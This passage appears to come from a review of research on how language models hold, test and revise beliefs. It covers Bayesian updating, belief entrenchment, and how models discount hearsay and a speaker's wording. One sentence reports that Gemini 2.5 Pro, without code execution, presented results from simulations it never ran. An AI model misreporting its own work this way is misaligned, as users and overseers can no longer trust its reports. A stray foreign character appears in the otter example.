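None of the 11 clear results came from a Llama model or from either of the two models with at least 70 billion parameters. The 36 results are also not independent, because each model appears three times and all the models judged statements from the same sets. The second estimator gave the expected direction in 26 combinations. Effects in base models were mostly close to zero, perhaps because the test is formatted as a conversation.

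Despite the matching, credence could still explain part of the effect if the less stable belief in a pair also tends to have the slightly lower credence. The credences in a pair differed by at most 0.0055 on average, but small gaps can matter near certainty. A credence of 0.995 leaves a 0.5% chance that the claim is false, five times the 0.1% left by a credence of 0.999. Matching on odds rather than probabilities would be a stricter test.

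The challenges also differ from conditioning because they express doubt without offering any claim x. They therefore test resistance to pressure, not whether a belief survives new information. A closer test would give the model claims that support P, count against it or have no bearing on it, and check whether its answers shift towards P, away from it or not at all, respectively. Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad likewise call for experiments that vary the relevance and strength of the information. They warn against treating stability as a score to maximise, because a false belief that survives all counterevidence would get a perfect score.

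### Consistency across neighbouring facts

*Illusions of Confidence?* (Xu and colleagues, January 2026) measures the support for a belief by testing the model on claims designed to relate to it. One of its questions is which Brazilian was vice-president of the International Mathematical Union in 2012. The answer is Marcelo Viana, so the neighbouring questions are about him. Some cover attributes he must have, some cover what follows from the answer, and some require the model to pick him out from similar people.

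The score, called Neighbor-Consistency Belief, is

S = p* × (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₘ)^(1/m),

where p* is how often the model answers the main question correctly and p₁ to pₘ are the same figures for its m neighbours. If the model always gets the main question right and answers four neighbouring questions correctly 100%, 90%, 90% and 40% of the time, S is the fourth root of 0.324, or about 0.75. A single neighbour that the model never gets right brings the score down to zero, even if it gets all the others right.

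Xu and colleagues collected 2,000 facts, with an average of 7.84 neighbours each. Qwen3-30B answered 995 main questions correctly in all 30 attempts, but its accuracy on those questions fell to 33.8% under misleading context.

They then tested whether the neighbours predict which answers a model will keep when given misleading context. Among questions that a model had always answered correctly, they compared the 35% with the highest scores to the 35% with the lowest. The misleading context came either from other AI agents in a conversation or from sources such as blogs and academic papers. The table shows accuracy when the models answered directly.

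| Model | Other agents: low scores | Other agents: high scores | Sources: low scores | Sources: high scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 74.0% | 84.0% | 79.2% | 87.2% |
| Qwen3-30B | 70.8% | 82.4% | 75.2% | 85.4% |
| Qwen3-30B Thinking | 77.3% | 88.1% | 77.8% | 87.1% |
| OLMo2-32B | 71.4% | 81.3% | 80.3% | 88.2% |

Answers with better-supported neighbours stayed correct more often in every comparison, by 8 to 12 percentage points. Accuracy excludes refusals, and the reasoning model, Qwen3-30B Thinking, declined to answer more often when the score was low. Refusing may be better than answering wrongly, but the table does not show these refusals.

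The neighbour score is clearer evidence than the challenge test, and the neighbours are relevant to the belief, unlike most of the claims in graded stability. But the score measures knowledge as much as belief. If a model wrongly believed that someone else had held the post, and all its other answers fitted that mistake, its score would be close to zero. Such a belief could still have high graded stability, which depends on what the probe classifies as true, not on what is true. The model also answers each neighbouring question separately, without supposing anything, so the score shows whether it knows the surrounding facts but not what it would conclude if one of them were false.

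Xu and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-32B to hold new beliefs more firmly. They taught it 100 facts it did not know, then trained it to give the same answers whatever text came before the question. Under misleading context, its accuracy on these facts averaged 60.6%, compared with 33.4% for the better of two ordinary training methods. They acknowledge that the same training could protect a false belief from correction. Their stress tests only push a model towards a wrong answer, so they cannot show whether the trained model would still accept a true correction.

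## Whether models update as Bayes' theorem requires

The challenges in Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad's last test expressed doubt but offered no evidence, so there was no correct amount for a credence to change. When someone learns something definite, the rules of probability determine how much her credences should change, so researchers can compare a model's update with that amount.

### Two demands on learning

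Suppose a doctor has a credence of 0.4 that a patient has an infection (H). She orders a blood test and thinks a positive result (E) has a probability of 0.5. Her credence in H given E is 0.6.

Conditionalisation requires a positive result to raise her credence in H to 0.6, the figure she already gives on supposing E.

The expected-posterior rule concerns her position before the result arrives. The credences she might end up with, weighted by how likely she thinks each result is, must average out at her present credence:

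Pr(H) = Pr(E) Pr(H | E) + Pr(not E) Pr(H | not E).

Suppose someone has a credence of 0.4 in a claim and thinks a test of it has a 0.5 chance of coming out positive. If a positive result would raise her credence to 0.6, a negative result must lower it to 0.2, because 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.4. If she expected to become more confident whatever the test showed, she should be more confident already. Statisticians call a series of credences a martingale if each one equals the expected value of the next, given what is known so far.

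Anyone with coherent credences who plans to conditionalise also obeys the expected-posterior rule, which requires their present credence to equal the expected value of their later credence. The reverse does not hold. A doctor who has a credence of 0.4 in a diagnosis and ignores every test result will stay at 0.4 whatever the results are, so she obeys the rule without learning anything from the tests.

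### Updates in token probabilities

Imran, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2025), in *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?*, test conditionalisation on models that have had no training beyond predicting text. Their items cover ten categories, such as novelists. For each item, they read three probabilities from separate instances of a model:

- The prior is the probability of "Jane Austen" after "My favourite author is".
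- The likelihood is the probability of "social observers" after "My favourite author is Jane Austen. I prefer reading".
- The posterior is the probability of "Jane Austen" after "I prefer reading social observers. My favourite author is".

Nobody can list every possible author, so they compare two at a time. For authors c₁ and c₂ and evidence x, Bayes' theorem requires

log [Pr(c₁ | x) / Pr(c₂ | x)] − log [Pr(c₁) / Pr(c₂)] = log [Pr(x | c₁) / Pr(x | c₂)].

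The left side is the update the model makes, and the right side is the update it should make given its own likelihoods. If "social observers" is four times as probable after Austen as after Shakespeare, the evidence should multiply the odds on Austen by four, so odds of 1:2 should become 2:1. The Bayesian Coherence Coefficient (BCC) is the correlation between the two sides over 6,460 such comparisons. The table gives the results for the smaller and the larger model that the paper lists from each family.

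| Family | Parameters (billions) | BCC | Slope of actual against required update | Updates in the right direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.14 and 1.61 | 0.477 and 0.595 | 0.351 and 0.329 | 64.4% and 67.9% |
| Pythia | 0.21 and 12.00 | 0.505 and 0.681 | 0.340 and 0.396 | 63.7% and 73.7% |
| Falcon 3 | 1.67 and 10.31 | 0.594 and 0.688 | 0.295 and 0.352 | 70.4% and 74.3% |
| Llama 3 | 1.24 and 8.03 | 0.658 and 0.739 | 0.381 and 0.457 | 73.8% and 74.7% |
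| Qwen 2.5 | 3.09 and 14.77 | 0.667 and 0.743 | 0.390 and 0.482 | 74.3% and 75.8% |

The BCC rose with model size in every family, apart from the two largest GPT-2 models, and its correlation with the logarithm of the parameter count was 0.906. But the BCC is itself a correlation, so it does not measure the size of the updates. A model that always moved half as far as it should would still have a perfect BCC of 1. The slope shows that even the best model in the table moved less than half the required distance on average. That model also moved the wrong way about a quarter of the time.

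Whether larger models look better or worse at updating depends on how the updates are scored. The abstract of an earlier version of *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes’ Theorem?* (2025) reports an error measure instead of a correlation, and by that measure the larger models were less coherent. Imran and colleagues think error measures penalise models for making confident predictions. Suppose a small model should update by 0.5 but updates by 0.15, while a large one should update by 2 but updates by 0.9. The large model makes 45% of the required update and the small one makes 30%, yet the large model's error is 1.1 and the small one's is 0.35.

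It is also doubtful that the slope should be exactly 1. The likelihood comes from a text that names the author first, and the posterior from one that names her second. People may write one of these texts more often than the other, so a perfect predictor of human writing need not satisfy the equation. Imran and colleagues acknowledge that the probability of a string of tokens may be a poor proxy for the credence that guides a model's actions.

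### Updates on a patient's record

*Incoherent Beliefs & Inconsistent Actions in Large Language Models* (Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues, 2025) uses a test closer to an ordinary conversation. The researchers randomly split the measurements in a patient's record into two parts. A model sees the first part, such as the number of pregnancies and a glucose reading, and answers T or F when asked whether the patient would count as diabetic. The token probabilities give its prior. It then sees the remaining measurements in a second turn and answers again, which gives its posterior. The researchers also ask the model how likely those remaining measurements are with and without diabetes, and use Bayes' theorem to calculate what the posterior should have been.

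If the prior is 0.30 and the likelihoods are 0.6 with diabetes and 0.2 without, the posterior should be 0.18 / (0.18 + 0.14), or about 0.56. A model that gives 0.90 is off by 0.34, for a squared difference of about 0.11. Among the seven models, Llama 3.1 8B had the lowest average squared difference, 0.06, and the others ranged from 0.11 to 0.25. These averages correspond to typical gaps of about 24 to 50 percentage points. Every model except GPT-4o also predicted the diagnosis less well after the full record than after half of it.

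Some of this gap may come from how Pal and colleagues read the credences. A model that has to reply with a single letter is making a prediction, and the best prediction is always the more likely outcome, as Wagner and Abend's coin shows. So a model could put 0.98 on T when its credence in diabetes is 0.7. The additional measurements might push more answers towards such extremes, which the Brier score penalizes heavily when they are wrong. Pal and colleagues also asked the models to state probabilities, but the models often refused, probably because of safety training about medical advice.

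### Supposed and learned evidence compared

Pal and colleagues calculate the probability a model should give after the new measurements, but they do not ask it beforehand what probability it would give. To test conditionalisation directly, researchers could ask "if E, how likely is H?" in one conversation, state E and ask how likely H is in another, and compare the answers. Pal and colleagues' patient records would suit this test well. Each row of the table is a separate conversation about the same invented patient.

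| What the record gives | Question |
|---|---|
| Age and weight | How likely is diabetes? |
| Age and weight | How likely is a high glucose reading? |
| Age and weight | If the glucose reading is high, how likely is diabetes? |
| Age, weight and a high glucose reading | How likely is diabetes? |
| Age, weight and a glucose reading that is not high | How likely is diabetes? |

Conditionalisation requires the model to give the same probability of diabetes when it supposes a high reading as when it finds one in the record. The expected-posterior rule requires the average of its answers for the two possible readings, weighted by how likely it thinks each reading is, to equal its answer from age and weight alone.

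Wording alone will change the model's answers somewhat, so the experimenters would also need to ask the "if" question in several ways and measure how much the answers vary. The record should list the glucose reading in every conversation, marked "not yet measured" where the model does not have it. If the reading were listed only when known, its presence might suggest that someone thought it worth mentioning, and the model would learn more than the "if" question had asked it to suppose. An invented record also avoids a problem with real news, from which a model learns only that somebody has reported E.

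This design seems more informative than asking for likelihoods, because both people and models may have difficulty estimating how probable a set of measurements is among diabetics. If the two answers differed, comparing them with the frequencies among real patients would also show which was more accurate. A model's answers might be accurate when it is asked to suppose a high reading but inaccurate when it is given one, or the reverse.

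*Same Answer, Different Future* (2026) compares three ways of giving a model a coin's chance of heads. The prompt asks the model to assume the chance, states that it is known exactly, or instructs the model to treat it as exact whatever it observes. The model then predicts the next toss and the number of heads in the next 100. If it also sees some actual tosses, they should not change its estimate when the chance is known exactly. When the model has only been told to assume the chance, a long run of tails might be a good reason to drop the assumption. Comparing these wordings can therefore show whether a model revises an assumption more readily than a known fact, even when both lead to the same first prediction.

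### Tasks with a known posterior

Filbry and colleagues used Dutch books to test credences at a single moment, and they also tested how models update over a series of observations. In one task, a model plays 20 Questions about animals. It asks yes-or-no questions, keeps a list of candidates, and rates how well each one fits the answers so far. Filbry and colleagues compare these ratings with the exact posterior calculated from the model's own likelihoods, starting from equal probabilities.

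Suppose the candidates are an otter and a dog. The model estimates that the答 answer to "Does it swim?" would be "yes" with probability 1 for an otter and 0.5 for a dog, and that the answer to "Is it a pet?" would be "no" with probability 0.9 for an otter and 0.1 for a dog. After those two answers, the otter should have a probability of 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.05), or about 0.95. The game tests only whether the model's conclusions follow from its own numbers, not whether it is right about dogs and swimming.

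The other task, ProteinWorld, has an answer that does not depend on the model. Each of its five worlds contains eight made-up classes of protein and six experiments for telling them apart. The prompt includes the prior and every distribution needed to calculate the answer exactly. Because the names are invented, recalled facts are of no use.

The gap between a model's probabilities q and the exact ones p is the Kullback-Leibler divergence,

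KL = Σ p(θ) log [p(θ) / q(θ)],

where θ runs over the hypotheses. It is zero if the two agree, and it punishes a model most for ruling out something that could still be true. With two hypotheses, giving 0.99 to one that deserves 0.90 costs about 0.14, while giving 0.90 to one that deserves 0.99 costs about 0.07.

Five open models answered without reasoning first, and all gave probabilities far from the exact posterior after only a few experiments. By the end, their average probability for the right answer was more than 30 percentage points below that of an ideal agent, which chose its own experiments. In ProteinWorld, the newer models often identified the most likely protein but gave it too much or too little probability, while the older ones did no better than chance.

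Reasoning reduced divergence almost to zero in the simple version of ProteinWorld for the three models that offered it, and Gemma 4 31B did as well as the ideal agent. Gemma's updates in 20 Questions were mostly consistent for up to ten questions. The remaining mistakes in ProteinWorld were arithmetic slips, and the models often rechecked a correct answer for thousands of tokens.

A harder version of ProteinWorld has no exact formula for the probabilities, so they have to be estimated by simulation. When Gemini 2.5 Pro had no way to run code, it identified the need for a simulation but then reported results from simulations it had not run. When it could use Python, it wrote a working simulation and came close to the right answer.

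ProteinWorld shows that a model can apply Bayes' theorem when the prompt supplies every number. A user who reports that her drug has been withdrawn supplies none, so the model would first have to estimate them. 20 Questions is better evidence about a model's own credences, but the starting probabilities are equal, so it tests how a model uses likelihoods and not how it weighs them against its own prior.

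### When exact updating gives worse answers

In *LLMs are not (consistently) Bayesian*, Chen, Jörke and colleagues (2026) compare several ways for a model to take evidence into account. They measure how far each one departs from an exact Bayesian update, which they call the information processing gap. Some methods were almost exactly Bayesian, while others seemed to follow a learned rule of thumb. The rules of thumb often did better on the task, which suggests that the likelihoods used in the Bayesian updates were wrong.

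A model that updates less than its own likelihoods require may end up nearer the truth if it wrongly treats related evidence as independent. Suppose a patient has even odds of having a disease, then turns out to have two symptoms, each four times as likely with the disease as without it. A model that treats the symptoms as independent should raise the odds to 16 to 1, a probability of 0.94. But if everyone with one symptom also has the other, the second adds no information, and the correct odds are 4 to 1, a probability of 0.80.

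In the diabetes experiment, by contrast, the calculated posterior usually predicted the diagnosis better than the model's direct answer. Exact updating appears to help in some settings and hurt in others. A departure from Bayes' theorem therefore indicates that a model's estimates are inconsistent, but not which of them is wrong.

### Credences that drift in a predictable direction

The expected-posterior rule has an advantage for open questions, because one can look for violations without knowing the answers or asking for a single likelihood. He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, look for them in models' reasoning. They fit the line

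b_after − b_before = M × b_before + constant

to many questions, where b_before and b_after are a model's degrees of belief before and after some reasoning. If M is positive, beliefs that start high tend to rise relative to those that start low, so the model tends to argue itself further into whatever it thought at first. He and colleagues call this belief entrenchment.

They tested six models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek R1, on forecasting questions, contested opinions from the Reddit forum ChangeMyView, and decisions about whether a conference should accept a paper. GPT-4o read the reasoning and rated the belief it expressed at each step. With step-by-step reasoning, M was positive in 51 of 54 combinations of model, instruction and domain. M averaged 0.037 for forecasts, 0.086 for papers and 0.103 for contested opinions. With an M of 0.103, two beliefs that start at 0.3 and 0.7 move about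 0.04 further apart in one step, which can add up over a long chain of reasoning. An instruction to think critically made hardly any difference overall. But when two copies of a model debated opposite sides of a forecast, M was negative in 12 of 18 cases, though none of these scores differed significantly from zero.

Random errors in GPT-4o's ratings cannot easily explain the positive scores. If it rates a starting belief too high by chance, the next rating will tend to be lower, which pushes M down. But the way models order their arguments could push M up. A model may decide on an answer early, open with a mild "there are some reasons to think so", and end with a firm conclusion. GPT-4o would then record a rising belief even though only the wording had become stronger.

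Another problem is that the rule concerns what a reasoner herself expects, while M measures what actually happens across many questions. Suppose a forecaster is underconfident, and 75% of the events to which she gives a probability of 0.6 come true. As good evidence arrives, her credences in those events will rise on average, even if she updates perfectly. A positive M can therefore mean that the starting credences were too close to 0.5. In forecasting, higher values of M went with worse Brier scores, which fits entrenchment better than underconfidence, but contested opinions cannot be checked this way.

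*From Drift to Coherence* (2026) avoids the need for a judge by using multiple-choice questions, because a model's exact probability for every answer can be calculated. The model answers the same question repeatedly with its earlier answers in view. Suppose it gives A a probability of 0.6 and B 0.4. If seeing answer A would raise the probability of A to 0.7, then seeing answer B must lower it to 0.45, so that the average stays at 0.6 (0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.45 = 0.6). The paper finds that the probabilities drift during the first few answers, which violates this rule. A model's own guesses contain no new information about the world, so this drift seems a clearer failure than a change in probability after reasoning.

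*When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* applies a similar check to stated probabilities. It uses the law of iterated expectation, which requires a model's estimate without an extra detail to equal the average of its estimates for each possible value of that detail, weighted by how likely each value is. The paper warns that a model could fail this test and still report the beliefs it acts on.

### Training a model on a Bayesian's answers

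Developers can also train models to update better. Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Fine-Tuning Yields Language Models That Are as Bayesian as Their Beliefs Allow*, study what such training changes inside a model. They use models that Qiu and colleagues trained to recommend flights. In each of five rounds, the model recommends one of three flights and then learns which one the traveller prefers. The flights differ in departure time, duration, number of stops and price, and the traveller always picks the one with the highest utility,

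U(o, θ) = o₁θ₁ + o₂θ₂ + o₃θ₃ + o₄θ₄,

where o₁ to o₄ are the features of flight o and θ₁ to θ₄ are the weights she gives them. An ideal Bayesian assistant starts with a probability for every possible set of weights. After each choice, it updates by

Pr(θ | choices so far) ∝ Pr(latest choice | θ) × Pr(θ | earlier choices),

and recommends the flight with the highest expected utility.

Two models started from the same version of Gemma 2 9B. One learned to imitate the assistant's recommendations, including the mistaken ones, and the other learned from the flights that travellers actually chose. After training, the first model agreed with the assistant 84% of the time and the second 69%, while guessing would agree about a third of the time. Nobody can know what a traveller likes in the first round, so her actual choice is partly noise to a model learning from it. The assistant's recommendation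 depends only on the evidence so far, which probably makes it better training data.

Measuring agreement with the assistant favours the model trained on its answers, so the tests on internal activations are more informative. Probes could read the assistant's beliefs about the traveller from both models, and more accurately from the imitator. Tsvilodub and colleagues then changed the activations to those typical of a different preference, such as a strong dislike of high prices, and checked whether the recommendation changed exactly when the assistant's would have. The imitator passed this test 77% of the time and the other model 52%, which is close to chance. Swapping the models' activation patterns brought both to 61%, so better beliefs explain only some of the imitator's advantage.

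Finally, they used the exact formula to calculate the best flight from the beliefs that the probes had read from each model. This raised agreement with the assistant by 2 percentage points for the imitator and 9 for the other model. The imitator's recommendations already used nearly all the information the probes could find, while the other model's left some of it unused.

It is less clear that either model updates in the ordinary sense of revising an earlier credence, since a network can reread all the previous rounds each time and form its belief from scratch. When Tsvilodub and colleagues blocked the flow of information so that the imitator had to gather the evidence at once, its agreement with the assistant fell from 84% to 68%. When they forced it to pass a running belief from round to round, agreement fell to 56%. The model seems to rely more on rereading than on a running belief, but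 neither alone explains its behavior. All of these tests use flight recommendations, so they do not show whether the training would help a model weigh news about a drug.

### Revising beliefs without numbers

A person can change her mind sensibly without ever putting a number on a belief. The Belief-R dataset from Wilie, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2024), in *Belief Revision*, tests this with a task that psychologists have used since 1989. A model reads that if a woman has an essay to finish, she will study late in the library, and that she has an essay to finish. It should conclude that she will study late. It then gets one of two further premises:

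- If the library stays open, she will study late in the library.
- If she has some textbooks to read, she will study late in the library.

Most people withdraw the conclusion after reading about the opening hours, because she cannot study in a closed library, but they keep it after reading about the textbooks, which are only another reason to go. The dataset has 1,074 problems in which the model should give up its conclusion and 670 in which it should keep it. Wilie and colleagues kept only the cases where at least four of five annotators agreed on the label.

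They tested about 30 models, the strongest of which included GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Sonnet. Their score averages accuracy on problems where the model should keep its conclusion and problems where it should withdraw it. No model scored much above 50%, which is what a model would get by always keeping its conclusion or always withdrawing it. Models that were better at withdrawing conclusions tended to be worse at keeping them. Step-by-step reasoning made little difference. These models date from 2024 or earlier, so the scores are mainly of historical interest.

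The task also penalises a logically correct answer. The question asks what must follow if the premises are true. If she studies late whenever she has an essay, and she has one, then she will study late, whatever anyone adds about the library. People withdraw the conclusion because the new premise makes them doubt the old one. If a model treats the premises as suppositions, the conclusion still follows, so some of its "failures" to revise may be correct answers to the question as worded.

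Belief-R tests only the model's conclusion, not which premise it has come to doubt. Probability theory offers some guidance on which premise to doubt. Suppose someone has a credence of 0.90 that the woman studies late whenever she has an essay and 0.95 that she has one, and treats the two claims as independent. This person then learns only that the claims are not both true. Either only the general claim is true (probability 0.045), only the claim about the essay is true (0.095), or neither is (0.005). Dividing by the total of 0.145 gives a credence of about 0.31 in the general claim and 0.66 in the essay. This person should therefore give up the general claim but still think, with less confidence, that the woman has an essay, even though the two credences were almost the same before.

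## Claims that rest on someone's word

Neither the premises in Belief-R nor the measurements in the patient records came with any sign that they might be false. But new information in a conversation usually comes from someone who could be mistaken. When a user says that regulators have withdrawn her drug, a model has to judge how much to believe her, and then how much to change its other beliefs that depend on the withdrawal.

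### From a report to its consequences

Suppose someone at a bus stop thinks there is a 0.2 chance that a bridge on the route is closed (U). The bus will be late (H) with a probability of 0.9 if the bridge is closed and 0.3 if it is open. Before she hears anything, her credence that the bus will be late should be

Pr(H) = 0.9 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.42.

A neighbour then tells her that the bridge is closed. She thinks he would say so with a probability of 0.8 if it were closed and 0.1 if it were open, since he sometimes mixes it up with another bridge. If r is his report,

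Pr(U | r) = (0.8 × 0.2) / (0.8 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.8) = 0.67,

Pr(H | r) = 0.9 × 0.67 + 0.3 × 0.33 = 0.70.

If she saw for herself that the bridge was closed, her credence in H would rise to 0.90.

The report therefore takes her 58% of the way from 0.42 to 0.90. This share does not depend on H, because it equals

[Pr(U | r) − Pr(U)] / [1 − Pr(U)] = 0.47 / 0.8.

The neighbour's word should also move every other belief that depends on the bridge 58% as far as the fact would. This calculation assumes that his words matter only as evidence about the bridge. That assumption would fail if he were the bus driver, chatting in a café, because the bus would probably be late whatever he said.

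On the same assumption, his report should make her less confident that the bus will be late only if he is more likely to say the bridge is closed when it is open than when it is closed. If he were equally likely to say it in both cases, her credence that the bus will be late would stay at 0.42. If he were a practical joker who had a 0.1 chance of saying it when the bridge was closed and a 0.4 chance when it was open, her credence that the bridge is closed would fall to 0.06, and her credence that the bus will be late would fall to 0.34. So thinking someone is unreliable is a reason to ignore what he says, but not to believe the opposite.

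### "You learned" and "someone said"

In *Hearsay or Fact?*, Jhang (2026) tested whether language models respond differently to a fact and to a report of it. The items come from a dataset in which people read a photo caption and a hypothesis about the scene, then wrote one sentence that makes the hypothesis more likely and another that makes it less likely. In one item, an older woman is using a computer, and the added sentence says she is at a counter in an Apple store, which makes it less likely that she owns the computer.

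A model rates the hypothesis from 0 to 100 without an added sentence, with one introduced by "Here is something else you learned", and with one introduced by "Someone said that". Each rating comes from a separate session. The movement is half the difference between the rating after the strengthening sentence and the rating after the weakening one. If these are 80 and 30, the movement is 25 points, whatever the rating was without an added sentence.

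Jhang tested 13 models in 15 configurations. One model ran at two levels of reasoning effort, and another ran both locally and through a cloud service. In all 15 configurations, the models moved in the right direction by an average of 16.1 to 28.9 points when they had "learned" the sentence. The reported wording reduced this movement by 2.0 to 8.9 points in 13 configurations. The exceptions were gpt-oss-120b, where the reduction of 0.9 points could be due to chance, and Qwen3.5-4B, which moved slightly further with the reported wording.

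The table shows seven of the configurations. A reversal is an answer that moves against the direction of the added sentence.

| Model | Movement when learned | Reduction when reported | Reversals when learned | Reversals when reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B (local) | 18.6 | 2.0 | 14.6% | 17.3% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 20.0 | 4.8 | 16.3% | 22.1% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 25.3 | 5.4 | 9.2% | 11.7% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 17.6 | 0.9 | 16.3% | 19.2% |
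| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 22.0 | 3.1 | 7.9% | 12.5% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, low effort | 26.6 | 4.1 | 6.2% | 9.2% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, high effort | 28.3 | 4.1 | 5.0% | 7.9% |

In the 13 configurations, hearsay reduced the movement by roughly a tenth to just over a third. Whether that is enough depends on how reliable an anonymous speaker is. Suppose a model gives the added sentence a probability of 0.2 beforehand and treats what it "learned" as certain. If the report reduces its movement by a fifth, it must give the sentence a probability of 0.84 after the report, which implies that the speaker is 21 times more likely to say the sentence when it is true than when it is false. That much trust may be reasonable, because people seldom invent details such as where a woman is standing.

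The dataset records only whether a sentence should raise or lower the probability, not by how much, so Jhang does not claim that the models update too much or too little. To test the size of an update, researchers could ask each model for the five probabilities in the bridge example and calculate what its answer to the report should have been. They could also vary the wording, since "someone said that" is the only form of report in the experiment, and "you learned" already implies that the sentence is true.

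### Why reports sometimes backfire

Jhang concludes from the reversals that reporting a sentence changes the direction in which ratings move, as well as reducing how far they move. But noise alone would produce some extra reversals. When the two small local models answered the same prompt twice, their ratings differed by 8 to 10 points on average. If a report reduces the true movement while the noise stays the same, more ratings will move in the wrong direction by chance. Noise is a weaker explanation for GPT-6.1 Sol, whose repeated ratings differed by only 2.3 points.

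Some individual reversals are too large to be noise. One item concerns two college football players, and the weakening sentence says the players are 10 years old. Gemma 4 26B gave the hypothesis 80% at first, 0% when it had "learned" the sentence, and 100% when someone had said it. The model may have dismissed the claim as absurd for college players, as Jhang suggests, but that would explain a rating that stayed at 80%, not one that rose to 100%.

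Jhang offers two possible explanations for such cases. First, adding "someone said" in conversation can hint that the speaker doubts the claim, and models may have learned this from text. If writers mostly use the phrase to introduce claims that turn out to be false, a reversal is even reasonable by the rule for the practical joker. Second, a model may start to reason about the conversation in which someone made the remark, so the report affects the hypothesis through something other than the truth of the sentence.

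The models also differ in which reports they discount. OLMo-2 raised its ratings by 14.4 points after strengthening sentences that it had "learned" but by only 4.7 points when the same sentences were presented as reports. Weakening sentences had the same effect either way. GPT-6.1 Sol did nearly the opposite, discounting weakening sentences most. They lowered its ratings by 24.7 points when "learned" and by 16.5 points when reported. Strangers are presumably as reliable about one kind of detail as the other, so neither pattern seems to come from carefully weighing hearsay.

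Reasoning may help. In a small follow-up with 30 hypotheses, Jhang measured how often the change after a strengthening sentence exceeded the change after a weakening one. Without reasoning, GPT-4.1 mini scored 91% for learned sentences and 82% for reported ones. When it reasoned for a few sentences first, the figures rose to 94% and 90%.

A model should also be less sure of its new credence after a report than after learning the same thing as a fact. Jhang tested this by asking models for five weighted estimates. In the five configurations that ran inside commercial agent software, the spread of the estimates shrank by 10% to 18% after the model learned a sentence. The spread was 6% to 11% wider when the sentence was given as a report than when it was given as a fact. Four of eight configurations without such software showed the same pattern, but the two small local models did not. The pattern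 would make sense if the spread tracked the weight of evidence, but part of it may be arithmetic, because learning a sentence pushes the estimates closer to 0 or 100, where they have less room to differ.

### Who says it, and how often

As with the two symptoms in the earlier example, a second report should count fully only if it is independent of the first. If another equally reliable neighbour has looked at the bridge and says it is closed, the probability should rise from 0.67 to 0.94. If he is only repeating what the first neighbour told him, the probability should stay at 0.67.

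Models do not seem to distinguish well between a repeated claim and one with several independent sources. Jhang summarises a 2026 study by Schuster and colleagues in which models had to choose between conflicting documents. The models preferred institutions to individuals and social media, but the preference reversed once a claim from a less credible source appeared several times. Repetition in one prompt is weak evidence of independent sources, so the reversal looks like an error.

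Models may also judge sources by the wrong feature. In a large 2026 test by Ashkinaze and colleagues, models were hardly better than chance at telling reliable sources from unreliable ones, and relied about twice as much on a source's popularity as on its reliability. Bajaj and Tiganj found that models defer more readily to an earlier answer when it is labeled as coming from a human expert. Deferring is sensible if the label is accurate, but anyone can label an answer as an expert's.

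Some languages mark hearsay in their grammar. In Turkish, for example, a verb suffix can show whether the speaker witnessed an event or heard about it from someone else. According to Jhang's summary, Karakaş and Şimşek (2026) found that people reading such sentences respond consistently to the source's credibility, while the effect in language models is unstable and often in the wrong direction.

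To discount a claim properly later in a conversation, a model needs a record that the claim was only reported. In *Truth for Believable AI*, Cochinescu (2026) builds a separate program around a model to keep this record. The program labels each claim by its origin: the model's own knowledge, a stored document, an inference or something the user said. It always hedges when it states a user's claim. If a user corrects a stored belief, the program accepts the correction when its confidence in the old belief is below 0.75 or a stored document supports the new one.

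In tests with a very small model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, the program accepted 44% of true corrections to its stored beliefs and 15% of false ones. The labels themselves did not bring the improvement Cochinescu had set as a target. The rule also has a gap, since a user can overwrite any weakly held belief even if a stored document contradicts her. The tests used "I believe" as the hedge, which does not show that the claim came from the user.

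### The speaker's wording

People signal how well they know something by the way they put it. Du, Kümpel and colleagues (2026), in *It’s Not What You Say, It’s How You Say It*, tested how 18 open models respond to such signals. They took 3,458 facts, replaced each with a falsehood such as "The capital of France is London", and expressed every falsehood in 19 ways. These include:

- an appeal to authority ("According to Wikipedia, the capital of France is London"),
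- hearsay ("I've heard that London is the capital of France"),
- a report of someone's belief ("My professor believes the capital of France is London"),
- a weak claim ("The capital of France might be London"),
- an imperative ("Remember that London is the capital of France"),
- an emotional appeal ("Just accept the goddamn truth that London is the capital of France!").

After each statement, the model answered in separate prompts whether Paris is the capital and whether London is. It counts as following the statement if it says no to Paris and yes to London, and as keeping to its own knowledge if it answers the other way round. The context-following rate is the number of times the model follows the statement divided by the number of times it does either. Du and colleagues included only facts that the model got right without the statement.

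Imperatives, emotional appeals and appeals to authority persuaded the models significantly more than the average wording, and weak claims persuaded them significantly less. By the reasoning in the bridge example, a wording should matter only if people use it at different rates for true and false claims. "According to Wikipedia" and "might" plausibly pass this test, because people who cite a source or leave out "might" tend to be right more often. Swearing at the listener fails it, because swearing does not make a speaker better informed.

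The effect of imperatives is harder to judge, because a model may take "Remember that London is the capital of France" as an instruction for the rest of the conversation. Another wording is "Suppose London is the capital of France", and a user who writes that may want the model to answer yes to London. A high rate of such answers can therefore reflect compliance or supposition as well as belief.

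Larger Llama and Gemma models followed the statements less often than smaller ones, while instruction-trained Qwen3 models followed them often at every size. In most pairs, instruction training made the model less likely to accept the falsehood, but in Qwen3-8B it raised the rate of acceptance by 10.6 points.

These results mainly show how models resist claims that contradict what they have learned. A model with no stored answer about a drug withdrawal may respond to wording quite differently. The rate also leaves out models that suspend judgement, because Du and colleagues dropped any answer other than yes or no, and a model that says no to both cities isn't counted for either side.

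### Acknowledging a belief without sharing it

A user's statement can be evidence about the world, but it is also evidence about the user. If she says she believes that regulators withdrew a drug she takes, a model can accept that she believes it and leave open whether they did. If she then asks, "Do I believe that regulators withdrew it?", the answer is yes, even if the drug is still on sale.

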